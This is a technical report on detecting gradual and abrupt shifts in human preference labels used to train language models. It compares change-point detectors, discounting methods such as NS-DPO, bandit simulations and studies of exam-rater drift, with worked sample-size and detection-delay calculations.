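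All of these tests monitor a quantity the team chose in advance, such as the share of cautious answers, which might stay the same even if answers became longer or more formal. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the quantity change during monitoring. The method uses past data to guess what has shifted, and bets part of an imaginary fortune on that guess before the next item arrives. The bet pays out according to how far the new item's value differs from the average of a calibration set, a sample from before monitoring began. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy should gain on average, so the argument that made the Shiryaev-Roberts threshold safe applies here too.

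On three collections of text and images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level. The guarantee is exact only for an infinitely large calibration set, although Zhou and colleagues found that 30 items gave effective control. Thirty is probably too few for the running example, because a share estimated from 30 labels is typically off by nine percentage points, which is more than the shift.

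### Repeated tests

When the team knows the date on which something might have changed, it can run a single before-and-after test. With the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of labels needed on each side is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.06² ≈ 1,010

About 1,000 labels from before the new vendor started and 1,000 from after are enough to detect a six-point shift four times out of five. A three-point shift needs about 4,100 labels from each period, and a one-point shift about 37,500.

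These calculations hold for one test on a date chosen in advance. A team that repeats the test every day risks a false alarm each time. If the daily tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 days would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Successive tests share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%. In *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) simulated a single stable series with a daily test at the 5% level. They found a false alarm in 18% of seven-day periods and 31% of 14-day periods.

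The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error by the number of tests. It is too strict here because overlapping tests share data. Martin and colleagues instead set the threshold by simulation. They generate 1,000 series in which nothing changes, run the daily test on each, and record the most extreme result within a set window, such as 14 days. If the team will tolerate a 20% chance of a false alarm in any such window, the threshold is the value that 20% of the simulated series exceed.

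In their simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 20% and a 14-day window, this method raised a false alarm in 22% of windows and the Bonferroni correction in 11%. When the average of the series jumped by one standard deviation at the start of the window, this method detected the change 57% of the time and the Bonferroni correction 45%. A false-alarm rate per fortnight is easier to plan for than an average per 100,000 labels, because reviewers schedule their work by the day.

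The method has two limitations for human feedback. The simulated series must resemble the real series when nothing has changed, and Martin and colleagues leave the method's behaviour under gradual change to future work. They also applied the method to smartphone data from 40 adolescents and young adults, and it found 86 change points in 34 of the participants at a tolerated false-alarm rate of 20% per week. Some of these change points are probably false, but there is no independent record of the participants' behaviour to check them against.

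A time-uniform test offers a stronger guarantee by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks. The GLR test of Besson and colleagues does this with a threshold that rises slowly as labels accumulate. For a 5% limit, their recommended threshold is 16.8 after 10,000 labels and 23.7 after a million. CUSUM has a constant threshold, so it will eventually raise a false alarm if a stable stream runs long enough. A team that can investigate an occasional false alarm may well prefer CUSUM for its shorter detection delay.

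### Clustered labels

The calculations so far treat every label as independent, but one annotator usually supplies many. In CIFAR-10H, the image-labelling dataset that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* uses, each crowd worker labelled 200 images in a row. Labels from the same person resemble each other, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 labels from different people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

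design effect = 1 + (labels per annotator − 1) × correlation between labels from the same annotator

If annotators differ in how often they favour the cautious answer, with a standard deviation of five percentage points around the average of 60%, the correlation between labels from the same annotator is 0.05²/0.24, or about 0.01. With 200 labels per annotator, even this small correlation gives a design effect of about 3, so 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 330 independent ones. A before-and-after test with different annotators on each side would need around 3,000 labels a side.

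Clustering also causes false alarms. If each annotator's 200 labels arrive together, a few annotators in a row who prefer cautious responses will look like a shift. A CUSUM threshold that would produce one false alarm per 100,000 independent labels might then produce one every few thousand. Mixing the annotators' labels helps, but comparing annotators with their own earlier labels works better because it removes stable differences between people. This comparison requires the same people to work before and after the suspected change, so it doesn't help when a new vendor takes over.

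### Many streams at once

A detector on the pooled labels can miss a shift that affects only medical questions or only one language. A team might therefore run a separate detector for each of 50 topics. If each detector averages 100,000 labels between false alarms, the team can expect one false alarm across all 50 for every 2,000 labels each topic receives.

Raising every threshold can restore the original false-alarm rate. By the first-order formula, allowing one false alarm per 5 million labels in each stream increases the detection delay from about 1,500 labels to about 2,000. If labels are spread evenly over the topics, about 100,000 must arrive in total before any one topic receives 2,000. A shift in one small topic may therefore go unnoticed for months, whereas one that affects every topic will show up much sooner in the pooled stream.

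*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) points out another problem with relying on the time between false alarms. If no stream has changed and the team acts on the first alarm, every change in its first report is false, however long the alarm took. The false discovery rate, the expected proportion of reported changes that are false, is then 100%. The paper proposes dividing this rate by the expected length of monitoring and limiting the result. A team that wants at most 10% false discoveries over an average of 10,000 labels per stream would set the limit at 0.1/10,000, or one in 100,000.

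Their procedure requires less evidence from each stream when more streams show signs of change. With 50 streams and this limit, the team reports a single stream only if its Shiryaev-Roberts value reaches 5 million, but it reports ten streams together if each reaches 500,000. This helps detect changes from causes such as a new vendor or new guidelines, which are likely to affect many topics at once. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that identifying which streams have changed can require more evidence than raising a general alarm.

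### What control charts show about slow drift

Factories have long monitored processes that drift, for example as a tool wears, so the statistical literature on control charts contains exact figures for gradual shifts, where the first-order formula is inaccurate. Knoth's help pages for a statistical software package, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, reproduce published results for CUSUM charts and for EWMA charts, which use a discounted average. All the charts below average about 1,730 observations between false alarms. The drift begins at the first observation, and its rate is in standard deviations (SD) per observation.

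| Drift per observation | CUSUM tuned to a 0.5 SD shift | CUSUM tuned to a 1.5 SD shift | Discounted average, γ ≈ 0.965 | Discounted average, γ ≈ 0.769 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 470 | 317 | 440 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 317 | 215 | 297 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 69.3 | 55.6 | 66.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The discounted average detects slow drift slightly faster than CUSUM, the reverse of what Srivastava and Wu found for abrupt shifts. But tuning matters more than the choice between them. At the slowest drift rate, switching from CUSUM to a discounted average cuts the delay by 6% to 8%, while tuning CUSUM to a small shift instead of a large one cuts it by 27%. A team that expects raters to tire or opinion to change should tune its detector to a smaller shift than the one it fears the drift will eventually produce.

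The table applies to the running example if each batch of 100 labels is treated as one observation. The share in a batch has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points and rises by 0.06 points per batch, a drift of about 0.012 SD. At the nearest rate in the table, 0.01, the delays are 56 to 69 batches, or roughly 5,600 to 6,900 labels, with 173,000 labels between false alarms. These delays are well below the first-order estimate of 8,900 labels, largely because chance fluctuations can push the tally over the threshold before its average would reach it.

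These charts work because they use past observations as well as the current one. A Shewhart chart, the oldest kind, judges each observation separately and raises an alarm if one falls outside fixed limits. At a drift of 0.01, it takes about 96 observations to raise an alarm, according to figures from Aerne and colleagues (1991) that RDocumentation reproduces. Discounted averages took 54 to 71 in the same study. Knoth calculates in *Compute ARLs of Shiryaev-Roberts schemes under drift* that a Shiryaev-Roberts chart takes about 50, but it averages only 500 observations between false alarms, so its result is not directly comparable with the table.

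A likelihood-ratio chart can also test for a steady drift directly. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, compares a chart that fits a steady drift with one that fits a jump. The drift chart detected linear drift sooner over a wide range of rates. It also better estimated when the drift had begun, which helps a team check its records for a cause. This advantage holds when the change is linear, but there is little reason to expect opinions or fatigue to change that way.

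*A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) advises against combining forgetting with detection by running a CUSUM on a discounted average. The average may be far below its normal level when an upward shift starts, and it must then recover before the CUSUM can begin to rise. For any design of the combined chart, the *Critique* finds a plain CUSUM that has nearly the same delay when monitoring starts afresh and a shorter delay in the worst case.

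### Moving baselines

The control charts in the table compare new observations with a fixed target. Many detectors for data streams instead compare them with recent data, so the baseline changes as the data change. Besson and colleagues describe one that splits the latest w observations in half and raises an alarm if the averages of the two halves differ by more than a threshold. KSWIN, which *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to monitor rewards, compares a recent window with a reference window. For yes/no labels, its test statistic is the difference between the shares of yes labels in the two windows.

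A moving baseline works for an abrupt shift if the window is large enough, because at some point the old labels fill one half of the window and the new labels fill the other. It can fail almost completely for a gradual shift. In the running example, two adjacent windows of 1,000 labels differ by only 0.6 of a percentage point on average, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect this difference about 6% of the time. If the team had kept 1,000 labels from before the rise and compared them with the last 1,000, the difference would be 5.7 points, and the test would detect it about 75% of the time.

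Longer windows would help, since two adjacent windows of 5,000 labels within the rise would differ by three points, enough for a power of about 86%. But they would take longer to detect a jump, and they would still miss a drift ten times slower. A discounted average is no better as a baseline, because it lags the share by the same amount (0.6 of a point with γ = 0.999) however far the share eventually moves. A detector that compares new labels with this average could raise no alarm while the share went from 60% to 90%.

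Restarts can hide drift in the same way. If an alarm leads the team to restart at 63%, that becomes the new baseline, and the remaining three points of the rise become a separate, much smaller shift. The team can guard against this by keeping a sample from the start of the project as a permanent second baseline. Over months, however, the prompts and the model's answers will also change, so this sample should consist of anchor items, which the team must pay people to judge again.

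## Simulations that compare forgetting with detection

In a simulation, researchers decide when and how the feedback shifts, so they can measure exactly how much reward each method loses. The most thorough comparisons of forgetting with detection use bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and receives a noisy reward, such as a click, only for that option. Researchers score each method by its total regret, which here means the expected reward lost by not choosing the current best option.

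### Abrupt changes in bandit problems

In October 2026, Gerogiannis and colleagues published a large set of experiments with Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), which combines a bandit algorithm, a change-point detector and a forced exploration schedule. The bandit algorithm, which is designed for rewards that never change, makes most of the choices. The detector applies a likelihood-ratio or Shiryaev-Roberts test to the average reward of each option. The schedule makes the learner occasionally try certain options even if they have given low rewards, so that the detector has data on whether they have improved. When the detector raises an alarm, the bandit algorithm discards what it has learned and restarts.

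Most of the simulations last 50,000 rounds and cover nine kinds of bandit problem. In the tests of abrupt change, new rewards replace the old ones at random times, on average about once every 76, 660 or 5,700 rounds. DAL had lower regret than methods based on discounting, sliding windows or scheduled restarts, many of which received information about the changes in advance. Its lead was largest when changes were rare. When they were frequent, the detector missed more of them and the lead narrowed. On nine real datasets, including news clicks, stock prices and results of Covid-19 treatments, DAL came first or about level with the best method.

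The simulated changes are probably much larger than most changes in human feedback, because each one gives the options new random rewards. A CUSUM needs around 750 labels to detect the six-point jump in the running example, so it would not be much use if judgments changed every 76 labels, or even every 660.

Detection also depends on which options the learner tries. In a separate test, the detector received only the rewards from forced choices. The runs contained 9.3 changes on average, and the detector found 5.1 of them, with a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. With a schedule that favoured options whose rewards already seemed to be changing, it found 6.3, with a mean delay of 1,030 rounds. That schedule made almost no difference to regret over 50,000 rounds, but reduced it by about 13% over a million. A team with anchor items could do something similar by sending out items more often when judgments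 on them seem to be shifting.

In the main experiments, the detector could usually also use the learner's ordinary choices, which probably supplied most of the evidence. Under the published formula, a learner with ten options to probe would not repeat its forced choices until after about 165,000 rounds, more than three times the length of a run.

### Slow drift

*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the work, also let rewards drift steadily from one random setting to another over the 50,000 rounds. The DAL method had lower regret than every other method tested, including WeightUCB, which discounts old rewards. This drift speed is realistic for human feedback. With yes/no rewards, the score of a typical option moves by roughly 1.3 over the run, or 0.000027 per round. That is close to the rate in the running example, where the cautious answer's lead grows by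 0.25 over 10,000 labels, or 0.000025 per label.

The October paper varies how fast the hidden weights that determine all the rewards change. In each round, the weights move by at most δ in a random direction. WeightUCB receives the true amount of movement in each run, which a real learner would not know.

| Type of reward | Smallest δ tested | Larger δ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the weights | DAL has lower regret | WeightUCB overtakes beyond δ ≈ 0.1 |
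| S-shaped, with continuous noise | WeightUCB has 7.3 times DAL's regret | WeightUCB still 3–4% worse at δ = 1 |
| Yes/no | WeightUCB has 3.4 times DAL's regret | WeightUCB overtakes beyond δ ≈ 1 |

The drift at both crossover points is very fast. The weights typically travel the full radius of the space of possible weights within about 140 rounds in the linear setting and about 11 in the yes/no setting. In the yes/no setting, a random walk would need a δ of roughly 0.01, about a hundredth of the crossover value, to move a score by 0.25 in 10,000 rounds.

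Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that a detector can do well when drift is slow because a tiny change per round is hard to distinguish from noise, so rewards look constant over the learner's recent history. An algorithm designed for constant rewards then works well, and DAL restarts it only once the accumulated shift is large enough to matter. When drift is fast, old data become misleading before the detector has enough evidence for a reliable alarm. They present this as a hypothesis, since DAL's mathematical guarantee covers only abrupt changes that are large enough and far enough apart.

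The result is compatible with the long detection delays for gradual shifts, such as the 6,000 or so labels that a CUSUM needs in the running example, because a long delay does little harm if little changes in the meantime. In Knoth's figures for a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.5 SD, a process that drifts by 0.01 SD per observation has moved by 0.57 SD when the alarm comes. With a drift ten times slower, it has moved by only 0.23 SD.

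Smooth forgetting and detection benefit from slow drift in much the same way. The evidence for a shift grows with the number of labels and with the square of the shift's size. If the share moves by s per label, the detection delay is therefore roughly proportional to s^(−2/3), and the shift accumulated by the time of the alarm is roughly proportional to s^(1/3). With the best discount factor, the memory length also scales as s^(−2/3) and the estimate's lag behind the true share as s^(1/3). If both methods are well tuned, slower drift alone should not give either a large advantage.

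Tuning therefore probably explains part of the 7.3-fold gap. WeightUCB sets its discount factor from the total movement, which counts every step of the random walk even though most steps cancel out. Over 50,000 rounds, the path of such a walk is more than 200 times as long as the distance between its start and end. A discount factor based on path length will make the algorithm forget much faster than it needs to. NS-DPO also sets its discount factor from a budget for total movement, so it would have the same problem with opinions that fluctuate from week to week without any lasting shift.

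Bandit results also make methods that respond late look better than they would in RLHF. In a bandit problem, an outdated estimate does no harm as long as the learner's preferred option is still the best, but in RLHF it can do harm even then.

### A detector that cannot raise an alarm

Wei and Luo introduced MASTER in 2021 to adapt almost any bandit or reinforcement-learning algorithm to changing rewards without advance knowledge of the changes. It runs copies of the algorithm over periods of different lengths and restarts when the rewards deviate further from the algorithm's estimates than theory allows in a stable environment.

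Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that MASTER's tests are ineffective for any realistic amount of data. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the deviation that each test measures cannot exceed 1. Even with the most lenient settings, the threshold for a run of T rounds is at least

c × (log₂T + 1) × ln T / √T

where c is 54 for one test and 18 for the other. With a million rounds, the thresholds are about 16 and 5, so neither test can raise an alarm. The paper gives 1.24 billion rounds as the minimum for the detection mechanism to work. This figure comes from the test with the higher threshold. By the same formula, the other test could in principle raise an alarm from about 80 million rounds, which is still far more than the million or so comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2. With the settings that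 Wei and Luo proposed for the simplest bandit, which has two options, the minimum rises to 143 billion.

Without alarms, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random times. In the paper's simulations of abrupt change, methods with standard change-point tests consistently did better. MASTER's theoretical guarantee did not rule out poor performance, because its bound on regret is larger than the worst possible regret until T exceeds 400 trillion. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, the proof of that guarantee also contains an error. They credit the discovery to *DARLING* (2026), which extends detect-and-restart methods to reinforcement learning. All this criticism comes from the group that developed DAL, but the arithmetic about the thresholds is easy to check.

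### Real ratings with simulated reversals

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's simulations are closer to human feedback because they start from ratings that real people gave in PRISM. A small model first learns from half of each person's ratings. The simulation then reverses the remaining ratings of some users, so an answer that a person had scored 85 out of 100 counts as a 16. The learner has to choose the best of four answers for each user. When half of the users reversed their preferences, the average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 were as follows.

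| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the best answer | 0.875 |
| PEARL (selective forgetting) | 0.641 |
| Restarting | about 0.62 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.999 | about 0.62 |
| Updating without exploring | 0.601 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | about 0.58 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 | 0.560 |
| Choosing at random | 0.542 |

Restarting and mild discounting performed almost equally well, and the choice of γ mattered more than which of the two methods was used. These results are only weak evidence about detectors. The paper describes existing restart methods as periodic, so the restarts probably followed a fixed schedule instead of responding to alarms. Every method also retrained on at most the latest 2,000 ratings, so all of them used a sliding window to some extent.

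PEARL uses a crude test for change, since any prediction that is worse than usual for a user triggers some forgetting. This happened in about 40% of interactions, a false-alarm rate that would be far too high for a detector that triggers a full restart. With stable preferences, PEARL still scored 0.681, compared with 0.684 for the method that never explores. False alarms matter much less when the response to each one is small and easy to reverse. PEARL's lead over that method was similar for abrupt and gradual changes, at 4.0 and 3.6 points.

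### Language models trained on shifting preferences

The main experiments on language models are by Son and colleagues, who tested NS-DPO, a method that adds a discount to the DPO loss. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model released by Meta in 2023 that is far weaker than current models. Each dataset has 100 time steps, and the researchers controlled how preferences changed from one step to the next.

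| Dataset | Change in preferences | Schedule | Training comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, survey questions on world issues | From US opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion | Gradual, over the middle third | 10,000 |
| UltraFeedback, general requests to chatbots | From the choices of one reward model (PairRM) to those of another (ArmoRM) | Abrupt, at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 |
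| Helpful-harmless, conversations about risky topics | From a helpfulness score to a safety score | Abrupt in some tests, gradual in others | 15,000 |

Accuracy in these tests is the share of new answer pairs that the trained model ranks in line with current preferences. In the abrupt tests, the researchers also varied the share of comparisons on which the old and new preferences disagree, from 50% to 100% on UltraFeedback and from 70% to 90% on the helpful-harmless data. NS-DPO beat DPO by up to 20 percentage points when nearly all preferences flipped and the change came late. In the gradual tests, NS-DPO led by over 10 points on the helpful-harmless data. On the opinion data, it scored above 60% and DPO around 55%, a gap the paper describes as nearly 10 points. Adding the time step to each prompt, which could in principle let DPO learn how preferences depend on the date, did not help much.

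The timing matters because it determines how much of the total weight belongs to comparisons made after the change. The table shows this share for γ = 0.95 per time step, the value used on UltraFeedback.

| Step at which preferences change | DPO | NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

Where old and new preferences conflict, DPO tends to learn whichever have more weight, and after a late change those are the old ones. NS-DPO gives the new preferences most of the weight in all three cases. It would not if the change came within the last 13 steps, which contain about 1,300 comparisons.

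The size of the shift matters just as much. Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO merely matches DPO when 70% or fewer of the preferences flip, although on the helpful-harmless data it was already ahead at 70%. In the running example, flipping as few as 6% of labels could produce the move from 60% to 66%, so the experiments give little reason to expect discounting to help visibly after a shift of that size. But accuracy is a coarse measure here because it ignores changes in how strongly people favour an answer.

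NS-DPO also matched DPO when preferences did not change. Son and colleagues take this as a sign that discounting does no harm, but the test may have been too small to show the harm. With γ at 0.95, discounting reduces the 10,000 comparisons to an effective sample of about 3,900, which increases the sampling error by about 60%. However, an accuracy measured on 500 test pairs is uncertain by about two points, enough to hide a modest loss.

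### The known date of the change

In the helpful-harmless experiments with an abrupt change, Son and colleagues did not use a fixed discount factor. They set

γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − t)

where t is the step at which preferences changed. Under this formula, a comparison from just before the change has about 1% of the weight of the latest one, or slightly less. For a change at step 81, γ is about 0.76, much lower than the 0.95 used elsewhere. The old data have almost no influence, so the method is close to a restart on exactly the right day.

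A real team would have to find the day preferences changed, either from its records of vendors and guidelines or with a change-point detector. The largest gaps in these experiments may therefore reflect the value of knowing that day as much as the value of forgetting. The language-model experiments do not include DPO trained only on comparisons made after the change, which would have helped to separate the two.

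A smaller simulation in the same paper does include something close to a perfectly timed restart. It replaces the language model with a simple formula and has 20 comparisons in each of 100 time steps. Preferences rotate from one setting to another during the middle third. A sliding window of 33 steps acts like the restart because it contains only comparisons from after the rotation. It reached about the same final accuracy as NS-DPO but needed more training steps. Larger windows, which include older comparisons, did worse. NS-DPO was easier to tune, with accuracy above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97. For a team that does not know when preferences changed, this tolerance is the better reason to use discounting.

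The simulated changes would probably have been easy to detect. Suppose a model trained on the old comparisons predicts 70% of them correctly. If every preference flips, its accuracy on new comparisons drops to 30%, and the first-order formula for CUSUM gives a delay of about 35 comparisons. If half of the preferences flip, accuracy drops to 50% and the delay is about 130 comparisons. Each time step on UltraFeedback contains about 100 comparisons, so CUSUM would raise an alarm within one or two steps of the change.

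### An apparent error in the gradual schedule

The formula for the gradual shift on the helpful-harmless data seems to have its weights the wrong way round. With r₀ as the old score and r₁ as the new one, the paper uses r₀ before step 33 and r₁ from step 66. In between, it gives

r = r₀ × (t − 33)/33 + r₁ × (1 − (t − 33)/33)

At step 33, the first weight is 0 and the second is 1, so preferences would jump to the new score. They would then drift back to the old score and jump to the new one again at step 66. This is most likely a printing error, because the paper's other two gradual schedules move in the expected direction.

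If the experiment did follow the printed formula, the comparison with DPO would still be informative, because DPO ignores the order of the data and the middle third contains almost the same mixture either way. NS-DPO would have had a slightly harder task, since the comparisons closest to the present would reflect mostly old preferences until step 66. But the reported gap of more than 10 points would come from two jumps and a reversal, so it would not be evidence about gradual drift. The opinion data would then be the only test of gradual drift in a language model, and the gap there is closer to five points.

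### Detectors in preference training

No published study appears to compare smooth forgetting with change-point detection by training the same language model on the same shifting feedback with each. Researchers have separately built the parts needed for such a comparison.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, combined detection windows with algorithms that learn from pairwise choices. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, developed a method to locate abrupt changes in a series of comparisons that follows the Bradley-Terry model. The method analyzes a complete series rather than raising alarms as data arrive. This suits a company that trains a model only after a batch of feedback is complete, because the comparisons on both sides of a suspected change are then available. Delay does not hurt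 the company as long as it discovers the change before training begins, whereas a bandit learner loses reward in every round of delay.

Only *Counterfactual Reward Model Training for Bias Mitigation in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a drift detector alongside a reward model. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal data and reconstructs unusual data poorly. The paper reports effective detection and fewer fairness problems, with little or no loss of performance, but does not compare the detector with forgetting. Autoencoders normally respond to unfamiliar inputs, so this one might miss a change in how people judge familiar inputs.

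Most newer work on changing preferences belongs instead to continual learning, where "forgetting" means the unwanted loss of earlier abilities. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes the general approach as a loss with one term for current preferences and another that keeps the model close to its earlier versions. *LifeAlign* (2025) uses a memory of earlier training to protect old behaviour while a model learns a sequence of new preference tasks. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines whether several rounds of DPO on different objectives weaken all earlier preferences equally, or whether the effect depends on how the objectives are related. These methods are useful when new preferences add to the old ones, but protecting old behaviour is a mistake if people have changed their minds. Deciding which case applies requires some knowledge of what changed.

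Systems that adapt to a single user face a similar choice. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) tracks preferences such as how long or formal answers should be by combining a sliding window, which follows recent changes, with a discounted average, which follows long-term trends. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent that never uses feedback on its actions must make mistakes at a constant rate if preferences can switch even once. An agent that updates after its first mistake following each switch makes about one mistake per switch. The second result assumes that each correction reveals exactly what the user wants. Ordinary labels are too noisy to do this, so a detector may need hundreds of them.

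### A rough comparison

There is no direct experiment, but the running example gives some idea of when each method does better. Suppose the share favouring the cautious answer alternates between 60% and 66%, with a jump after every L labels. The forgetting method uses the best γ for that L. Sampling contributes about 0.12 × (1 − γ) to its squared error at each label, and each jump of size d adds a total of d²/(2(1 − γ)). The detector is a CUSUM tuned to the correct shares, with one false alarm per 100,000 labels. After an alarm, the team averages only the labels since the estimated date of the change. With this method, the estimate is off by nearly six points for about 750 labels per jump.

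The table gives the approximate typical error of the estimated share, in percentage points. It also covers jumps between 60% and 80%, which the detector detects after about 90 labels.

| Labels between jumps | 6-point jumps, forgetting | 6-point jumps, detector | 20-point jumps, forgetting | 20-point jumps, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 20,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
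| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

For six-point jumps, the detector is better than forgetting only when the jumps are more than about 20,000 labels apart, and the difference is never large. For 20-point jumps, it is better once they are about 2,000 labels apart, and it nearly halves the error when jumps are rare. This agrees with DAL's results, where changes were large and the detector's advantage grew as the stable periods got longer. In these simulations, both methods have information that a real team would lack, and the labels are independent. Clustered labels would probably hurt the detector more, because they multiply its false alarms.

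### What simulated shifts leave out

The labels in NS-DPO's experiments come from reward models and survey percentages, so the experiments do not simulate annotators who get tired or misread instructions. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who scored a game-playing AI continuously for five to ten minutes per game. Similar behaviour often received very different scores. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, since a person may reward exploration at first and penalise it later. However, their plots do not clearly separate such a trend from random inconsistency.

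Their remedy is to compare only scores given within the same five seconds and turn them into pairwise preferences, rather than use discounting or detection. If a person becomes stricter over the session, both scores in a pair drop together and the preference stays the same. Comparisons in RLHF already have this advantage because an annotator judges both answers at once. Pairwise comparison protects against changes in strictness but not against changes in what a person values.

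Simulations also tend to change only the judgments, whereas a new vendor or project may also bring different prompts, answers and instructions. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on real preference datasets that differ in all these ways. In each test, a small model learned from one dataset and then labelled data for a larger model. One larger model, trained with the paper's own method for improving transfer, was more accurate than its small teacher by 0.3 points on the original dataset and by 4.7 points on a second dataset about helpfulness, but 2.6 points less accurate on a third. Simulations that only flip labels cannot reproduce such mixed effects. However, these datasets have no common timeline, so they cannot be used to measure how quickly a detector would respond.

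The most important omission is that the simulations don't consider whether the newest preferences are right. NS-DPO's experiments measure accuracy against those preferences, so they treat every simulated change as a value shift that the model ought to follow. If a new vendor made mistakes, the method that learned them fastest would score best, whether it used smooth forgetting or a restart soon after the change.

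## Measurements of human raters over time

Exam boards have studied changes in human judgment for decades, because the same essay should earn the same score in different years. Researchers who collect labels for AI started checking for them more recently. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished drift within a scoring session, when a rater gradually departs from the agreed criteria, from differences between sessions in how raters apply the criteria. In a feedback stream, drift within a session would look like a gradual shift, and a difference between sessions would look like a jump between batches.

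### Exam raters

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how severely each member of a group scored an exam essay in five successive periods. A severe rater gives lower scores than other raters for the same work. Over time, the raters drifted towards the mean severity. Some of this drift may be chance, because the most extreme estimates in any one period tend to be exaggerated. Real convergence can leave the group's average unchanged, so a detector that monitors only the share of each label pooled across raters could miss changes in most individual raters.

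Hoskens and Wilson also gave feedback on drift to the raters' table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to the raters. The planned comparison with a control group failed, which they attributed to contamination among the table leaders, so the study doesn't settle whether telling raters about their drift reduces it.

Drift seems to have mattered little in one large testing programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises work by three of the company's own researchers on tests that several US states used from 2016 to 2018. The researchers compared raters' scores with experts' scores for benchmark answers. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers and some essay traits, and moderately more lenient on other essay traits. The net effect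 on a student's result was less than one point, on tests whose scores span 432 to 582 points.

That total is reassuring for students, but less so for a team training a model. Opposite drifts on two essay traits can cancel in a total score. But if annotators became stricter about safety and more lenient about accuracy, the two drifts would shift a reward model's tradeoff between accuracy and safety instead of cancelling out.

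Drift within a session is clearer among clinical examiners. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, researchers inserted the same recorded performances among those that examiners scored in practical exams for medical students. A performance scored 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when it came late in the sequence than when it came early. This difference of 0.35 standard deviations is about three times the size of the shift from 60% to 66% in the running example. The researchers found no significant linear trend in the exam scores as a whole, so the drift was visible only in the repeated videos.

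### Scoring old answers again

The videos served as anchor items. The testing organisation ETS uses earlier exam answers for the same purpose. This year's raters rescore a sample of old answers, and analysts compare the new scores with the originals. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the usual comparisons can mislead because they ignore how analysts chose the sample. Analysts often select equal numbers of answers with each original score so that rare scores are well represented.

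Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example in which an answer is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2 the second time, whatever it scored the first time. The raters behave identically in all three samples below, and only the choice of old answers differs. A t-statistic above about 2 normally counts as evidence of a change.

| Original scores of the 100 answers | Change in average score | Size of the t-statistic |
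|---|---|---|
| 50 ones and 50 twos | None | 0 |
| 10 ones and 90 twos | Down 0.4 | 6.83 |
| 80 ones and 20 twos | Up 0.3 | 4.66 |

Preference labels have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 items from a stable stream, choosing the cautious answer for 600 and the bolder one for 400. If a second annotator agrees with the first 73% of the time, as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did, they will disagree on 270 items. The overall share of cautious labels stays at 60%, so 135 labels must change in each direction. That is 22.5% of the cautious labels and 33.8% of the bolder ones.

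If the team chooses 500 items of each kind as anchors and annotators judge them again, the share favoring the cautious answer will rise from 50% to about 55.6%, even though nobody has changed their mind. This false shift is nearly as large as the real one in the running example, and it would be highly significant in a paired test on the 1,000 items.

The simplest remedy is to draw anchor items at random, which keeps the original 60:40 ratio on average. Relabeling the same items also takes less data than comparing different ones, because each item serves as its own control. If the old and new labels agree on 73% of items, about 590 anchor items are enough to detect a shift from 60% to 66% four times out of five. Detecting the same shift with different items takes about 1,010 labels from each period.

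If a team needs a balanced sample, it can use the method that Donoghue and Sgammato recommend. It requires a second score for some answers from the original period. For each original score k, analysts take the answers that first received k and compare their average score on rescoring with the average second score in the original period. They then combine the results:

E = Σ wₖ × (average on rescoringₖ − average second scoreₖ) / √(Σ wₖ² × sₖ²)

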